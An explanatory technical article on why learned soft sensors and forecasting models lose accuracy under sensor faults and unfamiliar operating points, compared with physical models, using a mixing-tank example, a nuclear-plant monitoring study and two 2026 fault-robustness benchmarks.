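# Why learned models fail silently under sensor faults and unusual operating points, compared with first-principles physical models

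## Learned and physical models of a plant, and what counts as a silent failure

Factories, power plants, vehicles and weather services use mathematical models to estimate or forecast physical quantities such as temperatures, flows and concentrations. A first-principles (or physical) model starts from physical laws such as the conservation of mass and energy, usually with a few fitted parameters. A learned model's input-output relation comes from fitting recorded data, and the model may be anything from a regression line to a neural network.

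A broken sensor can feed a wrong number to either a learned or a physical model, and a change in how the plant runs can take either one outside the conditions in which it was checked. Many engineers expect the learned model to return a plausible wrong answer without warning, and the physical model to get worse slowly and visibly. Testing that expectation first requires knowing what the models do in a plant and what "silently" means.

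### Soft sensors

A soft sensor, or virtual sensor, is software that estimates a hard-to-measure quantity from available readings. Kadlec, Gabrys and Strandt wrote in *Data-driven Soft Sensors in the Process Industry* (2009) that soft sensors had become established over the previous two decades, so the idea is much older than the current interest in machine learning.

Plants use these models because some measurements are slow. *The Value and Use of Data in Chemical Engineering Practice* (Samavedham and Lakshminarayanan, 2022) explains that a plant can read temperature, pressure, level and flow every few seconds with mature, inexpensive instruments. Composition or viscosity usually needs a sample and a laboratory, and half an hour between results is common. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues, 2024) gives longer gaps of one sample per eight-hour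 shift or one a day. Between results, the plant can make product that misses its specification, and nobody knows until the next result comes back.

Oil wells are an extreme case. To find out how much oil, gas and water a well produces, operators route it to a test separator shared with other wells, wait for the flow to settle, and then measure. Grimstad, Løvland and Imsland (2023) report in *Multi-unit soft sensing permits few-shot learning in virtual flow metering* that this takes several hours and typically happens every 7 to 60 days, often under conditions that differ from normal production. Meters on the well itself give continuous readings, but they are expensive and tend to drift. Vehicles and wearable devices have the same problem on a smaller scale. In *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026) use test datasets that include the sideways velocity of a racing car,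 the temperature of a tyre and the charge left in a battery.

Grimstad and colleagues write the usual soft sensor as a function F(x; θ), which gives the expected value of the unknown quantity y from the available measurements x and a set of parameters θ. This is useful only if x carries information about y and is available more often than y. A soft sensor is most valuable where y is rarely measured, but that is also where engineers have the least data to fit and check it. A wrong estimate can therefore go unnoticed for hours or weeks, until y is next measured.

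### Where the function comes from

In a physical soft sensor, F follows from laws and known properties of the equipment. Samavedham and Lakshminarayanan show the procedure on a water tank with cross-section A, level h, inflow Q1 and outflow Q2. Conservation of mass gives

A dh/dt = Q1 − Q2.

The law does not determine how fast the water runs out at a given level. An experimenter finds this by holding the level at several heights, measuring the outflow at each and fitting a relation such as Q2 = k√h. So even this very simple physical model has an experimental part, and the accuracy of k depends on the quality of the experiment.

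Such a model needs little data because it has few parameters, and it applies to any process for which its equations hold. However, it is expensive to build and maintain. Grimstad and colleagues add that if the equations are too simple, engineers may be able to make the model fit only near the conditions used for calibration. The oil industry nevertheless favours physical models for estimating well flows, according to the same paper.

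In a learned soft sensor, F is a generic function fitted to historical data. Lawrence and colleagues describe how teams build one in practice. A team chooses input variables with help from process experts and collects past data. It deletes samples with outliers or missing values, and keeps only the input readings that have a matching laboratory value. It then fits a model to one part of the data and tests it on the other, trying a linear model before anything more complicated. If the results are good, the team runs the model online alongside the laboratory measurements for a while before using it in a control loop.

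Cleaning deletes outliers and gaps, which are often caused by misbehaving sensors, so it removes many of the examples of bad readings. The team cleans the data before splitting them, so the offline test also consists mostly of healthy readings. A good score on that test is evidence of how the model performs when the plant's sensors work.

A learned model doesn't have to be a neural network. A 2010 survey in Japan, cited in *Data Quality Over Quantity* (2022), found that over 90% of industrial soft sensors there used linear methods, and that the most pressing problem was upkeep rather than accuracy. By contrast, 77% of the 2015 to 2023 publications on data-driven soft sensors that Lawrence and colleagues collected used machine learning methods, mostly neural networks. Of the 534 publications they classified by type of evidence, only 13 reported a soft sensor in industrial use; 414 worked with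 industrial data and 107 with simulations. Companies do not publish everything they run, so the true share in use is probably higher, but most of the published evidence about these models comes from stored data.

A hybrid model combines physical equations with a learned part, for example an exact material balance in which a neural network supplies an unknown reaction rate.

### A tank that mixes hot and cold water

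A tank fed with hot and cold water is a simple enough example to follow both kinds of model with a pocket calculator. The hot water enters at 80 °C and F1 litres a minute, and the cold water at 20 °C and F2 litres a minute. Meters report both flows continuously. The outlet temperature T has no online sensor, but a technician measures it by hand once a shift and writes it down.

When the flows are steady and the tank loses no heat, the hot water gives up as much heat as the cold water takes in:

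F1 (80 − T) = F2 (T − 20),

and therefore

T = (80 F1 + 20 F2) / (F1 + F2).

With 10 litres a minute of each, T is 50 °C. This physical model has no fitted parameters, but it does make assumptions. The tutorial for the process simulator DWSIM gives the same weighted average, using mass flows, and notes that it works well when the heat capacity of the water is roughly constant. Using litres instead of kilograms adds another approximation, because water at 80 °C is 2–3% less dense than water at 20 °C. Allowing for that would lower T to about 49.6 °C. The example ignores this difference and treats the balance as the truth.

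For the learned model, suppose that the technician's records cover hot flows between 8 and 12 litres a minute, with the cold flow always near 10. Over that range T goes from 46.7 to 52.7 °C, and the curve is so nearly straight that the line

T = 35 + 1.5 F1

stays within about a third of a degree of it. A regression on the records would land close to this line. The cold flow does not appear in it because it hardly moved, and the records contain almost no information about what it does. Inside this range there is very little to choose between the line and the balance. A hand-held thermometer could easily be off by more than the gap between them.

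### Faults and operating points

A sensor fault is a reading that departs from the true value because of a constant offset, a slow drift, a stuck signal or some other defect. Such faults are often hard to notice. Brandt and colleagues point out that a faulty reading can stay within the valid physical range and still mislead systematically. Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, give the example of a channel that stays at its last valid reading and still looks plausible.

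The operating point of a process is the set of flows, temperatures, pressures and loads at which it runs at a given time. For the tank, it is the pair F1 and F2. The training region is the set of operating points that the training data cover, including the combinations of readings. Prediction outside this region is extrapolation. If the two flows in the tank had always risen and fallen together between 8 and 12, a hot flow of 12 with a cold flow of 8 would be within the normal range of each meter but outside the training region.

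EPA's *Performance Specification 16* (2017), a US rule for software that predicts smokestack emissions instead of measuring them, uses a coarser idea, the "operating envelope", which is a minimum and a maximum for each input. Predictions from inputs outside the envelope do not count as evidence of compliance, and the plant must have a plan to detect such cases and notify the operator. The rule also classes a working sensor as "defective" if it reads a value outside the envelope. The label is odd but makes sense for the prediction, since nobody has validated the model for that input, whatever the reason for it. The envelope applies to software based on physical principles as well as software based on regression.

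Operating points move for ordinary commercial reasons, such as a change in demand or in the price of raw materials. *Data-based Design of Inferential Sensors for Petrochemical Industry* (2021) describes a case from a refinery's catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. Towards the end of the test period, conditions in the unit appeared to change considerably, and all the advanced soft sensors drifted away from the measurements, while a simple reference sensor with three inputs kept performing well. Yet over 50 random splits of the unit's data, the reference sensor had the largest average error, 0.121 against 0.104 to 0.110 for the others. The case covers one unit and about nineteen measurements, so it proves little about simple sensors in general, but it does show that the ranking on ordinary test data can reverse when the operating point moves. The drift was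 visible only because there were still measurements to compare the sensors with.

### How large the error is, and whether anyone can tell

A silent failure is a large error in a prediction that looks plausible and comes with no warning. Graceful degradation is error that grows gradually with the disturbance and that people can notice as it grows. Both definitions cover the size of the error and whether anyone can detect it. Discussions often treat these as one property, but they can vary separately, as the tank example shows.

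Suppose the hot-water meter reads 11 when the real flow is 9, and the cold flow is 10. The outlet is actually at 48.4 °C, but the learned line gives 51.5 °C and the energy balance gives 51.4 °C. Both answers are about 3 degrees too high, and both look normal. The physical formula fails as silently as the learned one because conservation of energy cannot reveal a bad flow reading without another measurement to check it against.

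If the meter fails upwards and reads 100 when the real flow is 10, the learned line gives 185 °C, which is off by 135 degrees and which nobody would believe of water in an open tank. The balance gives 74.5 °C, a temperature that a mixture of these two streams could really have. An operator who knows that the tank normally sits near 50 °C would be suspicious of that value, but a program that only rejects impossible values would accept it. The physical model's error is therefore much smaller, but arguably harder to detect.

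*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) classifies failures separately by what is wrong with the output, whether the system signals the failure to its users, and how bad the consequences are. In its terms, the wrong temperatures above are unsignaled content failures, whereas a degraded mode is one the system announces. The paper uses "silent failure" for a system that delivers no output at all, which is nearly the opposite of the meaning here. The meaning here is closer to that in *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), which applies the term to autonomous machines that keep operating on a wrong estimate of the world around them.

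Most robustness measures cover only the size of a model's error. Windmann and colleagues write that forecasting models in industrial and safety-relevant settings must degrade gracefully, and they score them by their absolute error under a fault and by that error relative to the error without one. Brandt and colleagues also record how severe a fault has to be before a model does no better than always predicting the training average. Reporting relative and absolute error together is sensible, because a model whose error rises from 0.1 to 1 degree has become ten times worse but is still preferable to one whose error rises from 2 to 3 degrees. But none of these scores measures whether the plant's operators would have noticed the error.

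### The usual claim

Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings (2026), in *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima*, state the common view that a physical model extrapolates well beyond the operating data because its structure leaves few free parameters, whereas purely data-driven models "degrade rapidly outside the training set". Other authors are more careful. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) says that physical models can extrapolate given "suitable assumptions", and Lawrence and colleagues say only that first principles may enable extrapolation. Fink, Nejjar and colleagues (2025), in *From Physics to Machine Learning and Back*, describe virtual sensing mainly as a use of known physical relationships, but still list limited transfer across operating regimes among its weaknesses.

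Dake and colleagues warn that a physical model is only as good as its assumed structure. In their simulated chemical plant, a hybrid model that kept the known mass balances fitted the measurements accurately but still led to the wrong economic settings.

Almost all of these statements are about new operating points and the size of the error. The claim that learned models fail silently and physical ones gracefully goes much further, because it also covers broken sensors and assumes that somebody will notice when the physical model is wrong. The tank example gives some reason to doubt the claim on both points. A fair test would give both kinds of model the same faulty reading or unfamiliar operating point, and record the error and any warning the operators could have had at the time.

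## How a faulty reading passes through a learned model

The error a faulty reading causes in an estimate depends on how the fault changes the reading and how strongly the model responds to that input. Engineers have catalogued the faults fairly well, but a learned model's response is harder to know because it comes from the training data and nobody chooses it.

### Types of sensor fault

*Modeling, Detection, and Disambiguation of Sensor Faults for Aerospace Applications*, by Balaban, Saxena and colleagues, matches physical damage in eight kinds of sensor to its effect on the signal. The table draws mainly on that paper, but the definitions of saturation and spikes roughly follow Brandt and colleagues. The true value is x and the reading is y.

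| Fault | Reading | Example of a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | y = x + b | The bond between a thermocouple and a hot surface degrades, so the sensor sits cooler than the surface |
| Drift | y = x + d(t), with d changing over time | Long exposure to heat alters the metals in a thermocouple |
| Scaling | y = a·x | A vibration sensor's crystal partly loosens and picks up less stress |
| Noise | y = x + random error | Stray magnetic fields disturb a position sensor |
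| Spikes | y = x + a large error at isolated moments | A wire makes intermittent contact |
| Saturation | y = x within the limits, otherwise the nearest limit | The quantity goes beyond the instrument's range |
| Stuck value | y = c | A transmitter freezes |
| Missing data | no reading | Transmission fails, or a technician takes the sensor out for maintenance |

The published faults are often large. Balaban and colleagues found biases of 1.2% to 60% of the normal value, and drifts that ended 6% to 75% away from it, with a median of 29%. They also found very few records of real sensor faults, so these ranges come from only a handful of references. The ranges probably overrepresent large faults, which are easier to notice and write up.

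*Tureis* (2026), which covers smart-home sensors, defines a stuck-sensor fault as a fixed value that may lie inside or outside the expected range. It also separates faults that shut a sensor down from faults that leave it running but sending wrong data. That distinction can be lost before the data reach a model, because many data systems fill gaps by repeating the last valid reading. Windmann and colleagues simulate both stuck sensors and missing data this way. The model then receives the same kind of input from a dead sensor as from a working one with a steady reading.

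Faults can also occur in several sensors at once. Windmann and colleagues cite a buoy on which low battery voltage affected all the temperature sensors. Brandt and colleagues corrupt one sensor at a time. This makes it easy to see which input caused an error, but it leaves out cases like the buoy, where comparing the sensors with each other might not help.

### From the reading to the estimate

Suppose a soft sensor F estimates a quantity whose true value is y. The true inputs are x, and the readings contain errors e. The error in the estimate is

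F(x + e) − y = [F(x) − y] + [F(x + e) − F(x)].

F(x) − y is the error that the model makes even with healthy sensors, and an ordinary test measures it. F(x + e) − F(x) is what the fault adds. For a smooth function and a small reading error, calculus gives the approximation

F(x + e) − F(x) ≈ (∂F/∂x₁) e₁ + (∂F/∂x₂) e₂ + …

When one sensor is faulty, the error added to the model's output is the model's sensitivity to that input multiplied by the error in the reading. This rule is standard in measurement science. University of Reading's *Determining sensitivity coefficients* defines the sensitivity as the partial derivative of the model with respect to the input, and the university's *Introduction to sensitivity coefficients* adds that one can also find it numerically or by experiment. For a neural network, the numerical way is to change one input slightly and measure how much the output changes.

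This rule holds whether F was learned from data or derived from physics. In the mixing tank, the learned line T = 35 + 1.5 F1 has a sensitivity of 1.5 °C per litre a minute. The energy balance's sensitivity to the hot flow is 60 F2 / (F1 + F2)², which is also 1.5 when both flows are 10. The meter in the earlier example, which read 2 litres a minute too high, therefore put both estimates off by about 3 degrees.

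In a linear model, the output error has the same shape as the fault. A bias in the reading gives a constant offset in the estimate, a drift gives a drift, and noise gives noise. A tree ensemble splits each input at thresholds and gives a constant output between them, so a small bias may change nothing and a slightly larger one may make the output jump. The approximation is also inaccurate for large errors in curved functions, as it was for the balance when the meter read 100.

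A fault in one sensitive input is enough to spoil an estimate. Brandt and colleagues show that an offset in the blood-volume signal alone causes substantial errors in a neural network that estimates heart rate from six sensor signals.

### A meter stuck at its usual value

Suppose the hot-water meter on the tank sticks at 10 litres a minute. The flow then rises to 12, while the cold flow stays at 10. The outlet temperature is really

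(80 × 12 + 20 × 10) / 22 = 52.7 °C.

The learned line still receives a reading of 10 and gives 35 + 1.5 × 10 = 50 °C. From the same reading, the energy balance gives (800 + 200) / 20 = 50 °C. Both results are 2.7 degrees too low, but they match the tank's normal temperature. As before, the correct equation doesn't protect against the fault without another measurement, such as one from a meter on the outlet pipe.

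The error also changes with the hot flow. If the flow falls to 8 instead, the true temperature is 46.7 °C and both estimates are 3.3 degrees too high. The error is zero when the flow passes through 10, so a technician who takes a measurement at that moment will find the soft sensor accurate. If the flow spends about as much time above 10 as below it, the errors nearly cancel in a long average, and a check for a constant offset would probably miss them.

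Now suppose the cold-water meter is faulty and reads 14 when both flows are really 10. The balance gives 45 °C, which is 5 degrees too low. The learned line gives the correct 50 °C because it does not use the cold flow. The learned model is more robust to this fault only by luck, since it will be wrong when the cold flow really changes.

### Inputs that move together

The tank has few sensors, but in a real plant many readings rise and fall together. The training data may then contain almost no information about how much the model should rely on each one.

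Suppose the plant also logs the speed of the hot-water pump, converted into litres a minute, and that this signal S matched the flow meter throughout the training records. Any model of the form

T = 35 + a F1 + b S, with a + b = 1.5,

fits those records equally well. All of them give 53 °C at a true flow of 12 when both signals are healthy. If the flow meter sticks at 10 while S correctly shows 12, the estimate becomes 53 − 2a. With a = 0 it stays at 53 °C. With a = 1.5 it is 50 °C, and with a = 6 and b = −4.5 it is 41 °C. The test score cannot distinguish between these models, because the test data come from the same period, when the two signals agreed.

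In practice the signals never match perfectly, and the coefficients depend on small differences between them that are mostly noise. *Ridge Regularization* (2020) gives the algebra. Least squares computes the coefficients as (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, where X holds the input data and y the measured outputs. If some columns of X nearly repeat others, XᵀX is nearly singular, and tiny changes in the data can produce very different coefficients.

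Ridge regression, the usual remedy, adds a penalty on the squares of the coefficients. For the tank, it would choose a and b close to 0.75 each. With the meter stuck, the model would then give about 51.5 °C, which is 1.2 degrees too low but closer than 50 °C and much closer than 41 °C. The equal split comes from the penalty, however. The data contain no information about which signal should get more weight, so no fitting method can recover it. A neural network or a tree ensemble also has to divide its reliance between the signals, and the result may depend on a random starting point.

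Two learned models with the same test error can respond very differently to the same broken sensor. An engineer can find these differences by perturbing the inputs one at a time, but ordinary testing does not include that step. In a physical formula, the sensitivity to each input follows from the equation, so the engineer knows it in advance.

### A model that corrects its own inputs

Some learned models are built to find bad sensors. Nuclear plants have traditionally calibrated their safety instruments by hand at every refuelling, although fewer than 5% need correction. Operators would like to calibrate only the instruments that have drifted, which requires an independent estimate of what each sensor should read.

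In a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), J. W. Hines and colleagues at the University of Tennessee examined one way to get that estimate. The study appears in volume 3 (2008) of the NRC's *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment*. They used auto-associative kernel regression, partly because its structure resembles that of commercial products they could not test. An auto-associative model takes in a set of readings and returns corrected values for the same set.

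The model stores past plant states, each a list of all p readings at one moment. It processes a new set of readings x in three steps.

1. It calculates the distance from x to each stored state Xᵢ: dᵢ = √[(Xᵢ₁ − x₁)² + … + (Xᵢₚ − xₚ)²].
2. It turns each distance into a weight that falls as the distance grows: wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ² / 2h²), leaving out a constant that cancels. The bandwidth h sets how close a state must be to count as similar.
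3. It averages the stored states with these weights. The estimate for sensor j is Σ wᵢ Xᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢ.

For example, suppose the stored states for the tank's flow meter and pump signal are (8, 8), (10, 10) and (12, 12), with h = 1. The true flow is 12 but the meter sticks at 10, so the readings are (10, 12). These are equally far from (10, 10) and (12, 12), and (8, 8) is too far away to matter, so the estimate is 11 for both signals. The residual, which is the reading minus the estimate, is −1 for the faulty meter and +1 for the healthy pump signal. The residuals make it clear that something is wrong, but not which signal is at fault.

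A third signal that also reads 12 would help by raising the estimates to about 11.8, leaving residuals of −1.8 for the stuck meter and +0.2 for each of the others.

### Auto-sensitivity and spillover

The NRC study measures this behaviour by adding an artificial drift to one sensor at a time. Auto-sensitivity is the change in that sensor's own estimate divided by the size of the drift. Cross-sensitivity, or spillover, is the change in another sensor's estimate divided by the same drift. In the two-signal example, both are about 0.5.

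Auto-sensitivity determines how much of a fault remains visible:

residual = drift × (1 − auto-sensitivity).

If none of a sensor's drift passes into the model's estimate for that sensor, the whole drift shows up in the residual. If all of it does, the estimate follows the faulty reading exactly, so the residual is zero and comparing the two cannot reveal the fault. The faulty reading can also affect the estimates for healthy sensors, which gives them residuals of their own and can make them look faulty.

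Hines and colleagues built two models from recordings made while a reactor ran at high power. One covered three sensors that measure the same water level in the pressurizer, the vessel that controls the pressure of the reactor's coolant. Even with clean training data, its auto-sensitivities were 0.47, 0.71 and 0.43, and its spillover was between 0.27 and 0.36. A 1% drift in the sensor with an auto-sensitivity of 0.71 would leave a residual of only 0.29%. The other model covered nine flow and pressure sensors and had lower spillover, between 0.05 and 0.15. But one of its steam-flow sensors had noisy readings and an auto-sensitivity of 0.71, so it would have to drift by more than 3% for the model to detect the drift with confidence, compared with a general goal of about 1%.

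Later designs are meant to limit how far a fault spreads. Gola, Roverso and Hoffmann (2010), in *Large-scale signal reconstruction for sensor monitoring and diagnostics in nuclear power plants*, divided 792 signals from the Oskarshamn reactor in Sweden into 111 overlapping groups of about 50. Each signal belonged to seven groups, each group had its own simple model, and the final estimate was the median of the seven results. If a failed sensor corrupts one group's estimates of other signals, taking the median can exclude those estimates. When ten sensors drifted at once, the paper's plotted estimate for one of them stayed close to the true value.

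The median cannot protect the estimate of the failed signal itself in this way, because all seven models that estimate the signal also take it as an input. That protection has to come from the other signals in each group, of which there are about 49. *On-line process monitoring during transient operations* (Zio, 2019) instead adjusts the weights to compensate for inputs that appear faulty, and reports little spillover from simulated faults during a nuclear plant's start-up.

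### Faults in the training data

All these methods assume that the stored or fitted data are healthy. Chapter 4 of the NRC study tests what happens when they are not. Hines and colleagues damaged the 30,000 training observations, rebuilt the models and ran them on healthy data from later months. They tried three kinds of damage:

- outliers in 30 observations, each up to half the sensor's mean value
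- one sensor stuck for half the training period, at its mean, maximum or minimum
- one sensor drifting steadily over the last two-thirds of the period, ending three standard deviations off.

They then looked for signs that would warn an engineer. The most consistent sign was the correlation between sensors, which should be close to 1 for instruments that measure the same thing. The table gives the results for the pressurizer model, in which sensor 3 stuck or drifted. The study's error score measures inaccuracy on healthy data, so lower is better.

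| Training data | Correlation of sensors 1 and 3 | Error score, sensor 3 (% of span) | Auto-sensitivity, sensor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.994 | 0.102 | 0.43 |
| Outliers | 0.639 | 0.107 | 0.41 |
| Stuck at mean | 0.974 | 0.095 | 0.52 |
| Stuck at maximum | 0.555 or 0.627 | 0.080 | 0.63 |
| Stuck at minimum | 0.075 or 0.857 | 0.132 | 0.23 |
| Drift | 0.637 | 0.078 | 0.44 |

The table lists two correlations where the study's chapter and appendix give different values. The difference matters for the sensor stuck at its minimum, because a correlation of 0.075 would be impossible to miss, but 0.857 might go unnoticed if nobody knew the normal value.

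The sensor stuck at its mean almost went undetected. Half of its training record was a flat line, yet its correlation with sensor 1 fell only from 0.994 to 0.974, because the reactor was running steadily and the mean was close to the real level. The same fault was much easier to see in the nine-sensor model, where steam pressure varied more and the stuck sensor's correlation with a duplicate sensor fell from 0.970 to 0.650. Correlation is a useful check on training data, but it is poor at detecting a sensor that sticks near its normal value in a steady process.

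The error scores are even less helpful for spotting damaged training data. The models trained on a drifting sensor, or on one stuck at its mean or maximum, scored slightly better for that sensor than the clean model did. These differences are small and come from single runs, so they don't show that bad data improve a model, but they do show that a model trained on badly damaged data can still score well on healthy readings. The model trained with sensor 3 stuck at its maximum was worse at detecting drift in that sensor. Its auto-sensitivity was 0.63 instead of 0.43, so a 1% drift would leave a residual of 0.37% instead of 0.57%.

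Outliers hardly changed the model's error scores, but they made its uncertainty estimates unreliable. One method, which rebuilds the model many times from resampled data, produced a range for sensor 3 that should have contained 95% of the residuals but contained only 26%. The other method gave ranges so wide that they covered all the residuals, which makes small drifts harder to detect. The nine-sensor model was less affected, which Hines and colleagues attribute to the redundant information in its additional inputs.

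Their main recommendation is that a designated person look at plots of the training data, in addition to any automatic cleaning. Cleaning software easily removes values far outside the normal range, but it can miss small drifts and stuck readings within that range unless it is designed to catch them. Plant data archives can also introduce flaws. To save space, they often store a value only when it has changed by more than a set tolerance, and draw straight lines between the stored points when someone retrieves the data. Hines and colleagues therefore advise setting that tolerance to zero for any data that will train a model.

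## How much accuracy learned models lose when sensors fail

The sensitivity rule predicts the error when engineers know both the fault and the model. To measure accuracy loss more generally, researchers inject many faults into stored data and compare the models' estimates with the true values. Two large benchmarks of this kind appeared in 2026, MuViS-C for soft sensors (Brandt and colleagues) and SensorFault-Bench for forecasting models (Windmann and colleagues). Neither includes a first-principles model, so the results don't show whether physical models would lose less accuracy.

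### Ten faults on nine datasets

The nine datasets in MuViS-C cover particle pollution in Beijing (two), heart rate, battery charge, a concentration in a simulated chemical plant, tyre temperature, and the sideways velocity of racing cars (three). Brandt and colleagues trained six kinds of model on each dataset. Two of them, XGBoost and CatBoost, are ensembles of decision trees. The other four are neural networks, including ModernTCN, which slides filters along the time axis, and TST, a transformer.

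They then corrupted one input channel at a time with ten faults, including bias, drift, noise, saturation and a stuck value, at 20 levels of severity. At full severity, a bias shifts the reading by three standard deviations. The main score compares the error under faults with the error on healthy data:

error ratio = (mean error over all faults, channels and severities) / (error with healthy sensors).

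Error here means root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses. A ratio of 2 means that faults doubled this error on average. The table's first and last columns compare each model with the best one on each dataset, so a model that was the best on every dataset would score 1.

| Model | Error with healthy sensors | Error ratio | Error under faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernTCN | 1.03 | 2.11 | 1.40 |
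| xLSTM-Mixer | 1.22 | 1.53 | 1.21 |
| CatBoost | 1.30 | 1.39 | 1.16 |
| TST | 1.33 | 1.72 | 1.48 |
| XGBoost | 1.45 | 1.28 | 1.20 |
| PatchTSMixer | 1.89 | 1.40 | 1.71 |

ModernTCN was the most accurate model on six of the nine datasets when the sensors worked, but it had the worst ratio. The tree ensembles had larger errors to begin with but lost less accuracy when sensors failed. One likely reason is that a tree's output stops changing once a reading passes the last threshold, so an extremely high reading has the same effect as one just above that threshold.

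The ratio of a model's error with faulty sensors to its error with healthy ones is, alone, a poor guide to which model to use. On heart rate, ModernTCN's error rose from 2.4 to 5.3 beats per minute and XGBoost's from 9.5 to 12.4. ModernTCN has the worse ratio, yet it was more accurate with faulty sensors than XGBoost was with healthy ones. On tyre temperature, XGBoost was more accurate when sensors failed. Its error rose from 3.7 to 4.4 degrees, while ModernTCN's rose from 2.4 to 11.4, which is 38% worse than always predicting the average temperature from the training data. The tyre dataset has only 280 test samples.

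Stuck sensors reduced accuracy the most, with an average ratio of 1.92, followed by biases at 1.81. The milder form of saturation had little effect, at 1.07.

### When a constant guess would be better

Brandt and colleagues also recorded the lowest severity at which any fault in any channel made a model no better than always predicting the training average. All six models reached that point on every task, except for xLSTM-Mixer on heart rate and one of the pollution tasks. On the tyre and racing data, they reached it at low severities, between 0.05 and 0.15.

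An early crossing may come from a stuck sensor rather than a tiny bias. At a severity of 0.05, a bias shifts the reading by only 0.15 standard deviations, whereas a stuck sensor's reading freezes 0.15 standard deviations above its average and the channel then carries no information. The differences between models on this measure were also too small to be statistically significant.

### A mild result on a chemical plant and a severe one on batteries

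The Tennessee Eastman process is a simulated chemical plant that researchers have long used as a standard test. In MuViS-C, a soft sensor estimates one of the plant's concentrations from 33 other variables. Faults raised the error by 1% or less for five of the six models, and by 6% for ModernTCN. On the battery data, every model's error at least doubled, and ModernTCN's rose to 9.2 times its fault-free value.

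The models had little accuracy to lose on the chemical task, so their results there are weak evidence that soft sensors in chemical plants tolerate faults well. Always guessing the average concentration gives an error only 1.3 times that of XGBoost with healthy sensors, whereas on the battery data a constant guess gives about 27 times the error of ModernTCN with healthy sensors.

It is fairer to compare how much of its advantage over the constant guess each model lost. Calculated from the paper's averages, XGBoost's loss was about 2% of that advantage on the chemical plant and 14% on the battery, while ModernTCN's was about 28% and 32%. The chemical task really was easier for XGBoost, but most of the contrast between the two tasks for ModernTCN comes from how the ratio is calculated.

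The average also covers 33 channels, many of which probably contribute little to the estimate. At least one channel matters a great deal, because a single fault at a severity of 0.25 made XGBoost no better than the constant.

### Forecasts from faulty histories

SensorFault-Bench tests forecasts rather than estimates of the present. Each model uses the last 96 hours of readings to predict air pollution in Beijing or a wind turbine's power for the next 6 hours, or all the channels of an electricity transformer or a freeway network for the next 96. Windmann and colleagues corrupt these readings in eight ways: drift, attenuation, noise, spikes, two timing distortions, stuck sensors and missing data. Most of these faults affect up to half of the eligible channels at once, but missing data affects all of them.

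The table gives the mean squared error with healthy sensors, the error in each model's own worst scenario, and the ratio between them. These ratios are not on the same scale as the ones from MuViS-C, because they compare squared errors and describe the worst scenario rather than an average over all scenarios. A ratio of 1.25 here is an increase of only about 12% in root-mean-square error.

| Model | Beijing air | Wind turbine | Transformer | Freeway traffic |
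|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat past values | 0.353 → 0.477 (1.35) | 0.389 → 0.514 (1.32) | 0.634 → 0.817 (1.29) | 1.270 → 1.537 (1.21) |
| DLinear | 0.329 → 0.536 (1.63) | 0.340 → 0.428 (1.26) | 0.438 → 0.548 (1.25) | 0.684 → 0.806 (1.18) |
| GRU | 0.281 → 0.352 (1.25) | 0.346 → 0.368 (1.06) | 0.664 → 0.707 (1.06) | 0.726 → 0.932 (1.28) |
| ModernTCN | 0.301 → 0.452 (1.50) | 0.336 → 0.397 (1.18) | 0.462 → 0.562 (1.22) | 0.575 → 0.728 (1.27) |
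| TSMixer | 0.359 → 0.414 (1.15) | 0.353 → 0.443 (1.26) | 0.475 → 0.555 (1.17) | 0.631 → 0.814 (1.29) |
| PatchTST | 0.338 → 0.465 (1.38) | 0.354 → 0.426 (1.20) | 0.431 → 0.566 (1.31) | 0.453 → 0.759 (1.68) |
| Chronos-2 | 0.349 → 0.429 (1.23) | 0.401 → 0.466 (1.16) | 0.496 → 0.718 (1.45) | 0.602 → 1.150 (1.91) |

On three of the four datasets, the model with the lowest error when sensors were healthy did not have the lowest error when they failed. The exception was Beijing air. On freeway traffic, for example, PatchTST was clearly the best with healthy sensors, but ModernTCN was slightly better under faults.

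Chronos-2 is a general forecasting model pretrained on other time series, and Windmann and colleagues used it without further training. Its low ratios on the first two datasets mean little, because even without faults its forecasts were only about as good as repeating the last reading, or slightly worse. On the traffic dataset it forecast reasonably well without faults, but its squared error nearly doubled with them. Broad training did not protect it there, although it was the only model of its kind in the test.

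The loss also depends heavily on what the model has to predict. The worst-scenario ratios were between 1.06 and 1.45 for forecasts of all seven transformer channels 96 hours ahead, but between 5.6 and 7.5 for forecasts of only the oil temperature 6 hours ahead from the same inputs. Methods that are not learned can also react badly to faults. The highest ratio came from the rule that repeats past values, which has no fitted weights but copies a faulty reading straight into the forecast.

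### Equal test scores, different losses

In SensorFault-Bench, Windmann and colleagues repeated the search for the best PatchTST model with three random seeds. As in the tank example, faults affected almost equally accurate models very differently. On the Beijing data, the healthy errors were 0.338, 0.333 and 0.330, but the worst-scenario ratios were 1.38, 3.46 and 1.35.

The search that produced the fragile model contained 14 versions within 3% of the best validation score. Ten of them had an average ratio of 1.33, and noise was their worst scenario. The other four, all wide networks with a high learning rate, averaged 2.39, and spikes were their worst scenario. Choosing by validation score alone, as most teams would, selected the most fragile version.

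An average over all conditions can also hide a loss in the rare cases that matter most. *Hapi* (2026) describes a learned model that forecasts river flow and floods across the continental United States. Its developers tested it by adding random errors to the rainfall input. These errors resemble a bad weather forecast more than a broken gauge. At the highest noise level, the overall accuracy score for flow two days ahead fell only from 0.990 to 0.987, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The score for detecting 100-year floods, which penalises both misses and false alarms, was already low without the noise and fell from 0.269 to 0.039.

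### Training a model to expect faults

One way to make a model less fragile is to include damaged inputs in its training. Brandt and colleagues tested three methods for doing this on the TST transformer.

*Input dropout* removes whole channels at random during training. For each example, it picks which channels to keep and sets the rest to their average values. All combinations are equally likely, so a typical example is missing about half its channels, and the model has to learn to use whatever remains.

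In *adversarial training*, an algorithm takes some of the training examples and searches for the change in the readings that most increases the model's error, within a limit of 0.05 to 0.3 standard deviations. The model then trains on the altered readings, which discourages high sensitivity to any input.

*Fault-based pretraining*, introduced in *From Faults to Features* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2025), first trains a network to reconstruct signals that a program has corrupted. The program replaces stretches of the signals with their average, shifts them by a constant or adds noise. The network's weights are then frozen, and a small second network learns to make the estimate from the first network's internal output.

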